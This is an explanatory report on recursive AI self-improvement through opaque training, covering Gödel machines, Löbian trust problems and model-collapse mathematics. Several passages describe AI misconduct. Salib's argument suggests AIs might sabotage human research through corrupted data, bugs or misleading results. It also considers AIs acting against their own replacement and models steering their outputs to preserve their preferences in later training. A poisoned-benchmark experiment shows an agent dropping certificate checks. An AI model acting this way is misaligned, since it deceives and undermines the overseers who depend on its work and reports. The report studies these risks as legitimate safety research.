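# AI self-improvement through training that the systems do not understand

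## Two ways for AI systems to improve AI systems

In recursive improvement, AI systems help produce better AI systems, which then help produce still better ones. A system can do this by understanding its own workings well enough to redesign them, or by running a training procedure, on itself or a successor, that raises test scores for reasons nobody fully understands. The second way is much closer to how AI developers work today, since they only partly understand the models they train. It is an open question how far this way can go, and whether a model at the end of a long chain of such training would still do what people want.

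### How developers train a model

A modern AI model is a neural network, a long series of arithmetic operations that turns an input, such as a paragraph of text, into an output, such as a guess at the next word. The network multiplies its inputs by numbers called weights. Large models have billions of weights, and some have trillions. Before training, the weights are random, so the output is meaningless.

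Gradient descent is the procedure that adjusts them. The developer chooses a number, the loss, that measures how wrong an output is. For a text model, the loss is low when the model gave a high probability to the word that really came next. Calculus then yields a slope for every weight: how fast the loss would rise if that weight rose a little. The procedure moves each weight a small step against its slope,

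new weight = old weight − (step size × slope),

and repeats this on fresh examples an enormous number of times. With a step size of 0.01, a weight of 0.50 whose slope is 2 becomes 0.48. Trott, in *Is ChatGPT "grown, not made"?*, compares the weights to knobs, like the one that sets the temperature of a shower, which training turns according to the error.

Pretraining is the first and usually the largest run of this procedure, in which the model learns to predict the next word across a huge body of text. Fine-tuning continues the training on a smaller set of data, such as a few thousand conversations in which an assistant answers well. In reinforcement learning, the model makes its own attempts instead of copying example answers, a scoring rule grades them, and the weights shift so that high-scoring attempts become more likely. In distillation, a student model learns to reproduce the outputs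 of a teacher model, often including the probability the teacher gave to every possible next word. In self-distillation, the same model is both teacher and student. The teacher sees extra context, such as a reference solution, and the student learns to match the teacher's outputs without it.

A developer can run all of these without knowing what any weight is for. The rules of calculus give the slope for each weight regardless of what the weight means. According to Trott, people know the task, the mathematical operations and, for open models, often the training data and every final weight. But they cannot translate those numbers into an account of what the model will do and why. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, likes to repeat co-founder Chris Olah's remark that such systems are "grown more than they are built". Developers set the conditions, but the exact structure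 that results is hard to predict or explain.

### Redesign and selection

An AI system has self-understanding if it knows its own mechanisms well enough to predict what a change to them will do. For example, a hypothetical model often gets long additions wrong. It inspects its own network and finds that the weights that should carry a digit into the next column fail after the sixth column. It predicts that a specific edit will remove these errors without affecting its multiplication or its French. It then makes the edit, and the results match its prediction.

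Suppose a developer gives 1,000 programming problems to a model that writes mediocre programs, and has it write ten solutions to each. Ordinary software runs all 10,000 solutions against tests, and 3,000 pass. The developer discards the rest and fine-tunes the model on the 3,000. The new model solves more problems on the first try, so it can supply a better batch for the next round. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, calls this recipe (sample, keep the correct answers, fine-tune, repeat) the backbone of work on self-training for reasoning. It is an example of opaque training, which means changing a model by a procedure chosen for its good measured results, without an explanation of what changes inside the model or why.

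The tests in this example are a verifier, a check that does not depend on the model's own assessment. The procedure relies on these tests, but they can miss errors. A program can pass even if it works only on the tested inputs. Chen and colleagues describe the same problem in reasoning tasks, where a filter on final answers lets through lucky guesses with faulty reasoning, and the model then trains on them.

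The model that repaired its addition had a prediction of the repair's effects, including side effects, before making it, whereas the developer of the programming model learns a change's effects only by measuring them afterwards, and only the ones somebody thought to measure.

### What exactly is opaque

Talk of "black boxes" conflates three things people may not understand: the trained weights, what a particular body of data will do to a model, and why a learning method works at all.

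Researchers in interpretability, the study of what goes on inside networks, disagree about how opaque the weights are. Two leading teams have moved away from trying to explain networks completely. Google DeepMind's team announced this change in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025). Anthropic's team followed and now favours work that can help with safety within about 18 months, according to *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026). By contrast, *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an October 2026 essay by Cammarata from the research company Goodfire, proposes as a working hypothesis that people can now understand most neurons (the small units that make up a network), even in models with trillions of weights. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) summarises some of Goodfire's evidence. Removing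 the weakest 92% of neuron activations raised the tested networks' loss by only 2.9%, and most neurons had a single nameable role. The same post adds that nobody outside the big companies can tell whether the methods carry over to models of undisclosed design. Even if they do, labelling a network's parts is not enough to predict what happens when someone alters one.

A developer can read every training example and still be wrong about what the model will learn from them. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, two long-standing critics of AI development, explain in *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, that gradient descent strengthens whatever internal mechanisms most easily improve the score, which may not be the ones the developer had in mind. In their example, training often rewarded models for pleasing the user, and the models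 became sycophantic. Lindsey, who has far better access to the insides of a model than most people, still thinks safety work needs interpretability, partly to anticipate how training will shape alignment.

Cammarata's essay describes a method with a benefit that its inventors did not foresee. Researchers had found almost no interpretable neurons in the last layer of InceptionV1, an early image-recognition network. Engineers later changed the architecture of such networks to help the deep layers learn. With those changes, and with the same model size and training data, 99 to 100% of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret.

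A system can have one of these kinds of knowledge and lack the others. It might know that training on tested solutions works in general because it shifts probability towards outputs that pass, yet be unable to interpret any of its weights. It might understand the circuit that performs addition without knowing which documents produced it. Or it might find by trial that adding more mathematical proofs to the training data makes it better at programming, without having a theory of learning or understanding its own internals. Redesign and blind selection are therefore the ends of a scale, and most real techniques fall somewhere between them.

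Neel Nanda describes one such technique in the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*. Researchers used it to study how a model behaves when it recognises that it is being tested. They recorded the network's activations, the numbers it computes while processing an input, on a single pair of prompts and subtracted the difference, which worked. They had to know roughly where to intervene, but they didn't need anything close to a full explanation, and Nanda is scathing about how little the search for one had achieved.

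### From Good's machine to trained models

The statistician I. J. Good gave the classic account of recursive improvement in 1965. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person in every intellectual activity. Designing machines is such an activity, so the machine could design better machines, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. The first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Quotations often omit this condition, but the essay *Technological Singularity* includes it.

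In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) does not assume that the builders will fully understand the machine. Good writes in the abstract that designers need to understand more about the brain or about thought, but also expects the first ultraintelligent machine to use "vast artificial neural circuitry", and offers a theory that would only partly explain its behaviour. Good declines to guess what principles later machines might devise.

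Yudkowsky coined the term "seed AI", which LessWrong's *seed ai* entry defines as a general AI that improves by repeatedly rewriting its own source code without human help. In *Recursive Self-Improvement*, Yudkowsky (2008) gives the example of an AI that stores its memories with some algorithm X. When someone asks it for a better algorithm, it treats the request as an ordinary programming problem, solves it, and installs the result in itself. The improved system then works on the next problem, which may also be a part of itself. In Yudkowsky's view, human science never did anything comparable, because inventing it did not change the brain's wiring.

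Yudkowsky described the difference with two equations. If an investor spends the interest on a bond each year, the total received grows linearly, *y* = *m* · *t*, but if the investor uses the interest to buy more bonds, the total grows exponentially, *dy/dt* = *m* · *y*. Yudkowsky did not think anyone could forecast a real AI by solving such equations, and he accepted that a loop can stop producing improvements. For example, an optimizing compiler, a program that makes other programs run faster, can rewrite itself once, gain perhaps 50% in speed, and never improve again.

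Yudkowsky's account also included improvement without understanding. Natural selection has no insight and only tries small variations on the present design, yet it produced the human brain, and he saw no sign of diminishing returns in the record. In *Permitted Possibilities and Locality*, written two days later, he sketched three courses that AI might take. Programmers with little insight might build a crude but fast mind that improves itself to the level of a very clever human, comes to understand intelligence, and then improves rapidly. He called this the major nightmare scenario. Programmers with partial insight might instead improve a mind smoothly themselves, because it cannot handle its own redesign. He thought this less likely but could not rule it out. He thought only programmers with strong insight, building a system whose changes to itself are provably safe, could aim precisely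 enough for a friendly result.

Later AI development looks most like his second course. Researchers improved models by training ever larger networks on more data, and the models gained wide abilities without reading their own weights. Yudkowsky and Soares now describe AI systems as "grown, not crafted", the title of the chapter that their *Resources for Chapter 2* accompanies. Models have since begun to help with the training.

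### What researchers now call self-improvement

The old term "recursive self-improvement" is now also used for this work. *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (2026) searched a large preprint archive for the term and close variants and found 173 records. Of these, 114 reported an experiment on a working improvement loop, and 90 of those applied the term to their own system.

Chen and colleagues try to restore some order with two axes. The first is what the system improves.

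| What improves | Typical work | Papers |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour in deployment | Revising drafts, rewriting the agent's own prompts and tools | 393 |
| The model, through training | Learning from self-generated solutions, rewards or tasks | 340 |
| The evaluator | Building better judges, reward models and verifiers | 318 |
| The research process | Proposing hypotheses, running experiments, discovering algorithms | 139 |

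The remaining 60 papers deal with theory, limits and safety. The second axis is the degree of human oversight. At one end, a person reviews every change. In the middle, an automatic signal evaluates the changes, while people audit the outcomes and decide what to deploy. At the other end, the system generates, validates and applies its own improvements with no human review. Nearly all the papers belong to the middle group. They study what Chen and colleagues call bounded self-refinement, which is improvement against a fixed outside standard, as with the 10,000 programs. Open-ended improvement, in which the system also changes the standard or the improvement process itself, is rare.

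These counts mostly show where academics are active. Chen and colleagues ran extra searches for some topics, which inflated the counts in those rows, and one person did the sorting. Work inside the leading companies appears only if the companies publish it. More relevant to this report, neither axis records whether anyone knows why an improvement worked.

A stricter definition leaves the same gap. Pu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models*, divide a learning system into its present way of doing tasks (*h*), the choices that govern how it learns (*B*, such as the rule for selecting training data), and the procedure that revises those choices (*U*). With *E* for new experience, *F* for feedback, and a prime for the next cycle, one cycle runs

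*h*′ = *A*(*B*, *h*, *E*)

(*B*′, *U*′) = *U*(*B*, *h*′, *F*)

where *A* is the learning process. Only a system that revises *U*, and then uses the revised version, counts as recursive. Pu and colleagues illustrate this with a coding agent that keeps submitting untested patches. If it adds an instruction to run the tests first, it has changed *h*. If it changes which past attempts it trains on, it has changed *B*. If it replaces the method by which it picks such training rules, say with a search over several candidates, it has changed *U*. It can judge that last change by running trial cycles and comparing scores, with no theory of why the new method does better. A process can thus be fully recursive and fully opaque. Even Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical design that rewrites itself only after proving the change useful, differs from this agent in its grounds for accepting a change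 and not in its recursion.

### Capability and alignment across generations

Each model in such a chain is a generation if it helps produce the next through data, grading or research. The first question about a chain is where its gains in capability come from. A higher score after a round of opaque training may reflect information that the verifier supplied. It may instead reflect an ability that the model already had from pretraining and that further training merely brings out. Chen and colleagues say this possibility has become a research question of its own. The gain may also come from spending more on computing. Chen and colleagues cite a comparison of 34 ways to use extra computation when a model answers, in which the best gain was 7.1 points, at roughly 20 times the cost. These sources have different limits, and a chain that has used one up may stall or even get worse, as in model collapse,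 the loss of variety and accuracy in models trained repeatedly on earlier models' outputs.

The other question is whether alignment lasts. Alignment is a model's tendency to pursue what its developers and users intend, including when nobody is checking. Pu and colleagues separate the claim that one update meets the requirements from the claim that later systems that inherit and build on it still meet them. They add a third claim about changes to the improvement procedure itself. Such changes may weaken the checks on everything that follows.

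To judge whether alignment has survived a generation, people could fix the requirements before training and measure the parent system and its successor against the same list. The tests must have played no part in training or selecting the successor, and some must give it no hint that it is being tested. The parent's assessment is not enough, because a parent with a flaw may fail to notice the same flaw in its successor. One good result is also weak evidence that alignment will last over many generations. If every generation kept 98% of the intended behaviour of the one before, and nobody corrected the losses, the twentieth successor would keep about 67% of the original.

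Pu and colleagues cite an experiment by Roesner and Kohno in which a self-improving system dropped a security requirement. The experiment used Hyperagents, a system in which one AI agent edits both a second agent, which performs tasks, and its own procedure for making edits. The experimenters poisoned the benchmark with tasks whose websites had self-signed security certificates, and the editing agent responded by adding a standing instruction to skip certificate checks. Later agents inherited the instruction and wrote insecure code on harmless new tasks, even after further rounds on a clean benchmark. Because the instruction was text, a reviewer could find and delete it. If training had put the same habit into the weights, the reviewer would have had to catch it in the agent's behaviour or find it among billions of numbers.

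## Arguments about improvement with and without self-understanding

To avoid nasty surprises from a self-improving machine, a designer could forbid every change that the machine had not proved beneficial. In *Gödel Machines*, Schmidhuber (2003) worked this rule out in full for the Gödel machine, which applies it to all of its own code, including the part that decides on rewrites.

### Rewriting by proof

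The machine begins with two programs that run in parallel. The first interacts with the outside world and can be any ordinary learning method, even a poor one. The second searches for proofs. It starts from axioms, which are statements assumed to be true. These describe the hardware, the machine's initial code, what the designer knows about the environment, and the rules of arithmetic and probability. They also define a utility function, a formula that scores the machine's situation, typically by the total reward it can expect over the rest of its life.

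1. The proof searcher tries out programs that write proofs. Each gets a slice of time in proportion to a probability that the designer gave it at the start, and the total time doubles with each round.
2. One of these programs writes a candidate rewrite, which Schmidhuber calls *switchprog*.
3. The same program tries to prove that, at a stated moment in the near future, utility of running *switchprog* > utility of carrying on with the present code.
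4. If it succeeds, and the stated moment has not yet passed, the machine hands control to *switchprog*, which may overwrite almost everything, including the proof searcher.

If the machine keeps its present code, it also keeps searching, so the right-hand side of the inequality already includes every better rewrite that the search might find later. The comparison also includes a rewrite's effects on later rewrites. The machine therefore does not accept a small gain that would block a large one. The same test protects the machine's goal. It may replace its utility function only if the new one scores higher by the old one, so it cannot adopt a function just because that function assigns huge rewards. It also keeps any mistake that the designer made in writing the goal down.

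Such a proof can be simple. In one of Schmidhuber's examples, the machine proves that doubling a subroutine's speed is worth the trivial time the edit takes, without calculating the utility of making the edit or of not making it. But the guarantee covers only the rewrites the machine makes, and it may never make any. It skips any improvement whose value it cannot prove with the time and memory it has. Some improvements may be unprovable even with unlimited time and memory, since the logician Kurt Gödel showed that any consistent formal system rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable.

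Nobody has a comparable proof for a large trained network. A designer could copy all the network's weights and arithmetic into the axioms. But to prove that a round of fine-tuning will help, the designer would also have to define utility by a formula, and there is no agreed formula for a useful answer or an honest one. The designer would need axioms for the environment, which for a chatbot means its users, and would have to derive what billions of slightly altered weights will do on inputs that nobody has listed. Schmidhuber's answer to doubts about the messy real world is that a designer can add the axioms of probability. That helps with uncertainty, but the designer must still specify the possible environments and the reward, which a better theorem prover would not supply. People can hope to prove narrower claims about a network, for instance that a faster multiplication routine returns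 the same numbers as the old one.

Schmidhuber's earlier systems followed a looser rule than the Gödel machine's requirement of proof. Under the "success-story algorithm", a learner modified itself and from time to time undid the modifications that had not led to a lasting rise in its rate of reward. Schmidhuber reports that such learners solved a complex task in an environment they could only partly observe, though he considers the Gödel machine far more powerful in theory. In practice, most work has also used looser rules. For example, the Darwin Gödel Machine, a later coding agent that edits itself, uses benchmark scores instead of proofs.

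### The Löbian obstacle

Even an agent that can prove things about its own code has a problem when it considers a successor that also relies on proofs. *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* (Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, 2013) describes this problem, the Löbian obstacle, which comes from a theorem by the logician Martin Löb. The paper studies agents that approve the construction of very similar agents with similar goals, which approve further ones, like a repeating pattern of tiles.

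Fallenstein and Soares (2014), in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, give a version that is easy to follow. An agent has a safe default action, such as doing nothing. It takes a different action only if it can prove, in some formal theory *T*, that the action is at least as good as the default. It now considers replacing itself with a successor that has a better proof searcher but obeys the same rule and uses the same theory. To a person the successor looks plainly acceptable, because it will either take the default or take an action that it has proved to be at least as good. But this reasoning assumes that whatever the successor proves is true. To reproduce it inside *T*, the agent needs *T* to prove, for each relevant statement φ,

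if *T* proves φ, then φ is true.

By Löb's theorem, *T* can prove "if *T* proves φ, then φ" only when it can already prove φ. If φ is "0 = 1", this conditional amounts to the claim that *T* is consistent, and Gödel had shown that no consistent theory of this kind can prove its own consistency. To trust a successor's proofs that its actions are at least as good as the default, the agent would need *T* to prove the conditional for every action the successor might consider. *T* would then already have to prove that every possible action is at least as good as the default, which would make the default the worst possible policy.

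The agent can approve a successor that reasons from weaker assumptions. If *T*₀ is the standard axioms of mathematics, *T*₁ adds the assumption that whatever *T*₀ proves is true, *T*₂ adds the same assumption about *T*₁, and so on. An agent that uses *T*₇ can approve a successor that uses *T*₆. After seven rewrites, the agent uses *T*₀ and cannot justify another rewrite in this way.

Giving an agent an axiom that its successors' proofs are sound can make it put off its goal forever, as Fallenstein and Soares show with what they call the procrastination paradox. In their example, the agent wants a button pressed and does not care when. It can press the button now, or do nothing and face the same choice a moment later with its code unchanged. It reasons that if it waits, its later self will either press the button or find a proof that the button will get pressed anyway, so waiting is fine.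 Its later self reasons the same way, and the button is never pressed. An agent that uses only the standard axioms presses the button, because it cannot trust its successor's proofs and so cannot justify waiting.

This problem has a partial solution. A computation could settle whether a statement such as "up to time *t*, the AI does not destroy the world" is true for any given *t*. For statements of this kind, logicians can construct an endless series of sound theories, each of which proves that any such statement provable in the next theory is true. An agent that restricts itself to these statements can keep justifying rewrites of itself indefinitely.

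Fallenstein and Soares note that their agent closely resembles a Gödel machine. The two are essentially the same if the agent's default is to keep choosing actions by proof, and it is then very hard for the agent to prove that any rewrite is worthwhile. Schmidhuber's theorem about the quality of the rewrites still holds, but the machine may never rewrite itself.

### Successors whose actions nobody can predict

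An agent that got around Löb's theorem still could not check a smarter successor's actions one by one, because if it could predict them in detail, it would already be as smart. Fallenstein and Soares call this the Vingean principle in *Vingean Reflection* (2015), a Machine Intelligence Research Institute report on reasoning about more intelligent future versions of oneself. They argue that the agent must reason about its successor abstractly, and that the usual model of rational choice, expected utility maximisation, does not capture such reasoning.

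Chess programs show how such trust can work. Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* points out that anyone who writes a superhuman chess program loses the ability to predict its exact moves but becomes more confident that it will win. *Vingean reflection* (Yudkowsky, 2016) gives the example of Deep Blue, the IBM computer that played Garry Kasparov. Its programmers did not know which moves it would play, but they knew how it searched through possible moves, so they had good reason to believe that it was trying to win.

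The developers of a trained network usually don't understand how it works, so they judge it by its past performance. That is enough for chess, because wins are easy to score and future games will be much like past ones. Past performance is much weaker evidence that a model will be honest when nobody is checking, because developers have to check the model to collect that evidence.

Löb's theorem does not restrict a developer who picks the successor with the best test results, because no step of that choice requires a proof. It therefore does not limit how far opaque training can raise capability. In their MIRI report, Fallenstein and Soares concede that real agents are unlikely to base their behaviour entirely on proofs, but they give two reasons to study proof-based agents anyway. A self-improving system would probably use formal logic when it needed very high confidence in some property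 of a successor's code, and similar problems may arise without proofs. They cite a system by Christiano and colleagues that used probabilities to avoid the Löbian obstacle but ran into almost the same form of the procrastination paradox.

*Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) credits Stuart Armstrong with the observation that the Löbian obstacle does not apply to agents who reason probabilistically. Armstrong did not show that such agents would preserve their properties through successive versions, but Demski and colleagues sketch some conditions under which they would. The Löbian obstacle therefore seems specific to reasoning by proof, while the procrastination paradox can arise whenever an agent trusts its successor enough. Developers who leave a known flaw in each model because they expect the next model to be better at fixing it are reasoning much like the agent in that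 paradox.

*AGI and the Knight-Darwin Law* (2020) reports a related limit. If a truthful AI creates another truthful AI, and knows both its code and that it is truthful, then the new AI is less intelligent than its creator in a certain formal sense. The limit does not apply to a developer who trains a model without understanding it, because the developer has the model's code, in the form of weights, but does not know that the model is truthful. The result therefore does not rule out a model more intelligent than its developer.

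### Would an AI want a more capable successor?

If an AI cannot trust a successor, perhaps it will decline to build one. A two-paragraph forum post, *If Alignment is Hard, then so is Self-Improvement*, concludes from this that a misaligned AI could not improve itself explosively unless it could also solve alignment. Salib (2024), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, develops the idea at length. Salib, a law professor, does not claim that AI systems really have wants and fears, only that capable goal-seeking systems will act as if they did. With its assumptions spelled out, the argument runs:

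1. Any level of capability is compatible with any goal, so a successor will not share its maker's goals just because it is smarter.
2. Nearly every goal gives a capable system reason to gather resources and protect itself, so a successor with different goals is a threat to its maker.
3. The AI has no reliable way to give a successor its own goals.
4. An AI that is able to improve itself is also able to understand premises 1 to 3.
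5. The AI has lasting goals and chooses what serves them.
6. The AI can act on its choice, and neither people nor rival AIs will bring about the improvement regardless.

Therefore the AI will not build a more capable successor until it has learned how to align one.

Premise 3 is the surprising one, because an AI could copy its objective function, the code that scored it during training, into its successor, which seems to give it an advantage over people. But training can instil a goal that merely coincided with a high score, so copying the function may not pass on the AI's actual goal. Salib cites an agent that was rewarded for opening chests, each of which took a key. During training there were always more chests than keys. When researchers later put the agent in an environment with twice as many keys as chests, it still collected all the keys, though half were useless.

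Salib imagines an AI that makes paper clips. Training rewarded it for bending metal, so it came to value bending. It trains a successor with the same reward formula, but the successor discovers that casting paper clips is more efficient and comes to value casting. The successor is an improvement according to the formula but a disaster to an AI that values bending. To pass on that value, the first AI would have to find it among billions of weights.

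So the AI's reason to hold back is that it doesn't understand itself. An AI that could locate its goals in its own network and copy them would have much less reason to hold back. A Gödel machine doesn't have this problem, because its utility function is written into its axioms. If Salib is right, a misaligned AI that understands itself is more likely to improve itself than one that doesn't.

Salib supports premise 4 by comparing how hard three problems are. Most people can follow the argument that a more capable AI might be dangerous, few can advance the state of the art in AI, and nobody has solved alignment. An AI would probably acquire these abilities in the same order, so it would recognise the danger of a more capable AI before it could build one. If alignment turned out to be easier than improving AI, people would probably solve it soon too. Salib predicts that progress will level off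 for a time around human level, "at least if the AIs have any say". Progress has not paused since 2024, but this hardly tests the prediction, because the companies decided to continue.

Some improvements, such as running the same weights on faster hardware, seem to leave an AI's goals unchanged. Salib accepts that this carries less risk, but replies that the AI might need to build a chip factory, which people would notice. Salib's shorter version of the paper also cites the philosopher Nick Bostrom's argument that a change of speed alone can alter a system's priorities. Neither reply is very strong. Better software can speed up a network without a new factory, and the AI would have to weigh the possibility of altered priorities against an obvious gain.

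The AI could also make copies of itself. Salib answers that each copy would be a competitor if the AI had a goal such as "maximise the metal that I bend", and that goals will probably refer to the AI itself because training rewards it for what it does. But the same training could just as well teach the AI to want metal bent by anyone, since both goals earn the same reward in training. Salib relies on this same ambiguity elsewhere.

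Premise 6 is the weakest, because developers choose what to train. They can tell a model to write training code, or train on its outputs without asking it anything. Salib recognises that people may advance capabilities themselves, and suggests that AIs might resist by corrupting data, adding bugs to code or producing misleading results. Salib counts this as a way AI might save people from themselves, but a company that relied on AI for its research would probably consider it sabotage.

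Salib also sets aside improvement by "pure external selection pressures" as less reliable than deliberate research, and excludes tools that have no model of their own goals. The argument therefore leaves out much of opaque training, in which a developer does the selecting and the model need not intend anything.

Premise 5 is also open to doubt. A model may pursue different things in different conversations, or care only about finishing its current task. If that task is to prepare data for a successor, the model loses nothing when the successor turns out differently.

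An AI with firm goals might still accept the risk under competition. Let *q* be the chance that a successor shares its goals, *V* the value to the AI if it does, *L* the value if it does not, and *S* the value of building nothing. The AI gains by building when

*q* · *V* + (1 − *q*) · *L* > *S*.

With *V* = 100, *L* = 0 and *S* = 40, the AI needs a better than 40% chance of success. If it expects its developer or a rival to replace it soon, *S* may fall to 5, and any chance above 5% is enough. Salib mentions that people tend to stop running obsolete models, and treats this as a reason for AIs to hold back human research. If they can't hold it back, the prospect of being replaced gives them a reason to attempt self-improvement despite the risk.

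Salib hopes AIs could avoid such races better than people can, since there may be only a few AIs and they could show one another their code. But as Salib admits in a footnote, showing code helps only if the other AI can understand it, and weights may be no easier for an AI to read than for a person.

### Data that systems choose for themselves

Salib's AI faces a clear decision about whether to create a successor. *Research agenda: Supervising AIs improving AIs* (Pope, 2023) describes a process that may involve no such decision. The post, which summarises work with Owen Dudney and Roman Engeler, distinguishes improvements to the training algorithm, such as a new network design, from improvements to the training data. Pope tentatively considers data improvements more dangerous.

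One reason is that models get most of their behaviour from data, while changes to algorithms have mostly been "value neutral". The transformer, the design behind today's language models, is better than the older LSTM at learning from examples in its prompt, but Pope sees no reason why either should be more hostile to users. Pope makes a similar point about people, whose values have changed mostly through culture and much less through changes in the brain's basic learning machinery. Another reason is that new algorithms seem unlikely to break existing alignment methods. Developers could replace a transformer's attention mechanism with an alternative called Hyena and still train the model on human ratings, perhaps after some annoying adjustments. Pope's last reason was that models could already curate data well but were far from human level at AI research. This reason is weaker now that models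 help with the research too.

The claim of neutrality is a judgement based on examples, and Pope calls for experiments on whether new capabilities interfere with alignment methods. The claim is most plausible for network designs and optimisers. But Pope's list of algorithmic factors also includes loss functions, and a rule that scores a model on how much it pleases users can plainly change what the model pursues. Pope acknowledges that the distinction between algorithm and data is similarly unclear in people, whose inborn reward circuits work more like a way of labelling data than like an architecture. A change that is neutral towards values can also affect oversight. For example, the new architecture that made late-layer neurons in image networks easy to interpret could have done this without altering any values.

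The feared mechanism is a loop in which a developer trains a model on human writing, then has it correct the grammar and remove implausible claims before training the next model on the result. Suppose the model is slightly biased against some group of people. It will remove favourable texts about them as implausible slightly more often than hostile ones. If the collection starts with 1,000 of each, and each round removes 5% of the favourable texts and 2% of the hostile ones, about 599 favourable and 817 hostile texts will remain after ten rounds. In Pope's account the imbalance grows faster than this, because each new model learns from the skewed collection and filters with a stronger bias. Political opinions, factual beliefs and habits of style could grow stronger in the same way.

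The meaning of words might drift as well. Pope gives an example in which reinforcement learning made a model's final answers in mathematics more accurate but introduced more mistakes into its written reasoning. People control models largely through language, so if a model's words no longer mean what they used to, instructions and explanations become less reliable.

None of this requires the model to want a successor or know that it is making one. Correcting grammar does not look like a dangerous decision, so it would not trigger the fear that Salib describes. Pope adds that a future model might realise that its outputs will shape later training and use them to preserve its current preferences. Researchers have since begun to test this possibility.

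Developers can keep some of the original data in later training to limit drift. Pope cites researchers at Meta who trained a model on a series of new tasks and kept almost all its performance on the earlier ones by mixing in 1% of the old data. That result concerns skills and may not carry over to values. If the system picks which old examples to keep, its choices can also reinforce one another over time.

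Pope's group also proposed a way to find changes that nobody thought to test for. The method collects many simulated conversations from a model before and after fine-tuning, clusters them by meaning, and uses another model to label each cluster. If 90% of the texts in a cluster labelled "positive statements about geese" come from the fine-tuned model, the training may have made the model more positive about geese. The method can only find changes that show up in the simulated conversations.

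## Mathematical models of training on a predecessor's output

Pope's grammar-correcting loop combines a biased filter with repeated training on a model's own output. The repeated training can damage the model even if nothing in the loop favours one kind of text over another. The simplest example uses a normal distribution instead of a neural network. A normal distribution is a bell curve fully described by its mean and variance.

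### A bell curve fitted to its own samples

Suppose the true curve has mean μ and variance *v*. The first model is a bell curve fitted to *n* samples from the true curve. Each later model is a bell curve fitted only to *n* samples from the model before it.

Maximum likelihood, the standard fitting method, chooses the curve that makes the samples most probable. It takes the samples' average, x̄, as the mean, and their average squared distance from x̄ as the variance. This variance tends to come out slightly too small, because x̄ comes from the samples themselves and so lies closer to them than μ does. The exact relation is

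average of (*x* − μ)² = average of (*x* − x̄)² + (x̄ − μ)².

Over many repetitions the left side averages *v* and the last term averages *v*/*n*, which leaves *v*(1 − 1/*n*) for the fitted variance. Every round shrinks it by the same factor, so after *k* rounds

expected variance = *v* · (1 − 1/*n*)ᵏ.

With 100 samples a round, about 61% of the variance is left after 50 rounds and 37% after 100. With a million samples a round, the variance takes a million rounds to fall to 37%.

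As the variance shrinks, the mean drifts. Each round moves the mean by a random step, and the expected squares of these steps add up to *v*, which is also the total variance lost. The chain therefore ends as a narrow spike, typically about one original standard deviation from the true mean.

Dividing by *n* − 1 instead of *n* corrects the bias and keeps the expected variance at *v* in every round. But *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* (Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally, 2024) proves that the variance still goes to zero with probability one, on a time scale of roughly *n* rounds. Each round multiplies the variance by a random factor that averages 1, and long products of such factors usually shrink. For example, if the factor is equally likely to be 1.5 or 0.5, one round of each leaves 75% of the variance. The average stays at *v* because a few runs have very large variance, while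 the variance of a typical run shrinks. With 100 samples, the median run keeps only about 36% of its variance after 100 rounds.

In a language model, rare words correspond to the curve's tails. If a word appears once in a million-word corpus, and the next corpus is a random sample of the same size, the word has a 37% chance of not appearing in it. Once a word disappears, later models cannot recover it. Suresh and colleagues proved that a word with λ occurrences in the original corpus survives *k* rounds with a probability of at least 1 − e^(−λ/*k*). A word that occurred 100 times therefore has at least a 63% chance of lasting 100 rounds. Their formulas give a word that occurred once about a 2% chance of lasting that long.

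### The collapse experiments of 2024

*AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov et al., 2024), published in *Nature*, brought the problem to wide attention. It distinguishes early model collapse, in which a model loses the tails of the original distribution, from late collapse, in which its output barely resembles the original and often has very little variance. In addition to finite samples, it identifies models too limited to match the data and flaws in the learning procedure as sources of error.

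Their main language experiment used OPT-125m, a Meta model with 125 million weights. They fine-tuned it on Wikipedia text, which lowered its perplexity from 115 to 34 (perplexity measures how badly a model predicts real text). Then they cut the text into blocks of 64 tokens (word pieces), had the model continue each block, fine-tuned the next model on the continuations, and repeated this for nine generations. They reported that performance worsened by 20 to 28 points of perplexity when later rounds included no original text, but only slightly when each round included a random 10% of it. Later models also produced some strange sequences that the first model would almost never have written.

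Part of this narrowing probably came from generating text with beam search, which looks for the most probable continuation and so favours common phrasing even before any sampling error. The larger limitation is that in the theorem and the harsher experiment, each generation's output replaced all earlier data, whereas developers have no reason to delete their old data.

### Keeping the old data

Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, compared replacing the data with accumulating it. In their mathematical model, the task is linear regression: the system learns a set of coefficients that predict a number from several inputs. Each round, the current model labels a new batch of examples, with some random noise, and the next model learns from the labels. If *E* is the first model's expected error, the error after *k* rounds is

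with replacement: *E* · *k*

with accumulation: *E* · (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/*k*²) < 1.645 · *E*.

The terms are squared because the batch added in round *k* makes up 1/*k* of the data. Its noise moves the fitted coefficients only 1/*k* as far as it would if the model were trained on that batch alone, so it adds 1/*k*² as much squared error. The sum of 1/*k*² over infinitely many rounds is π²/6, or about 1.645. For example, with ten inputs, 111 examples a round and a noise variance of 1, the first model's error is 0.1. After 100 rounds, the error is 10 if each new batch replaces the old data and about 0.16 if the batches accumulate, even though only 1% of the accumulated data is original.

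Generating more data doesn't keep the error bounded if each round discards the old data. Even if each round generates as much new data as the accumulated pile would have held, the error after *k* rounds grows like the logarithm of *k*, slowly but without limit. These results could hold on average without describing a typical run, since the bell curve shows how far the two can differ. *Context Collapse* (2026) proved for individual runs that, with probability one, replacement leads to collapse and accumulation prevents it.

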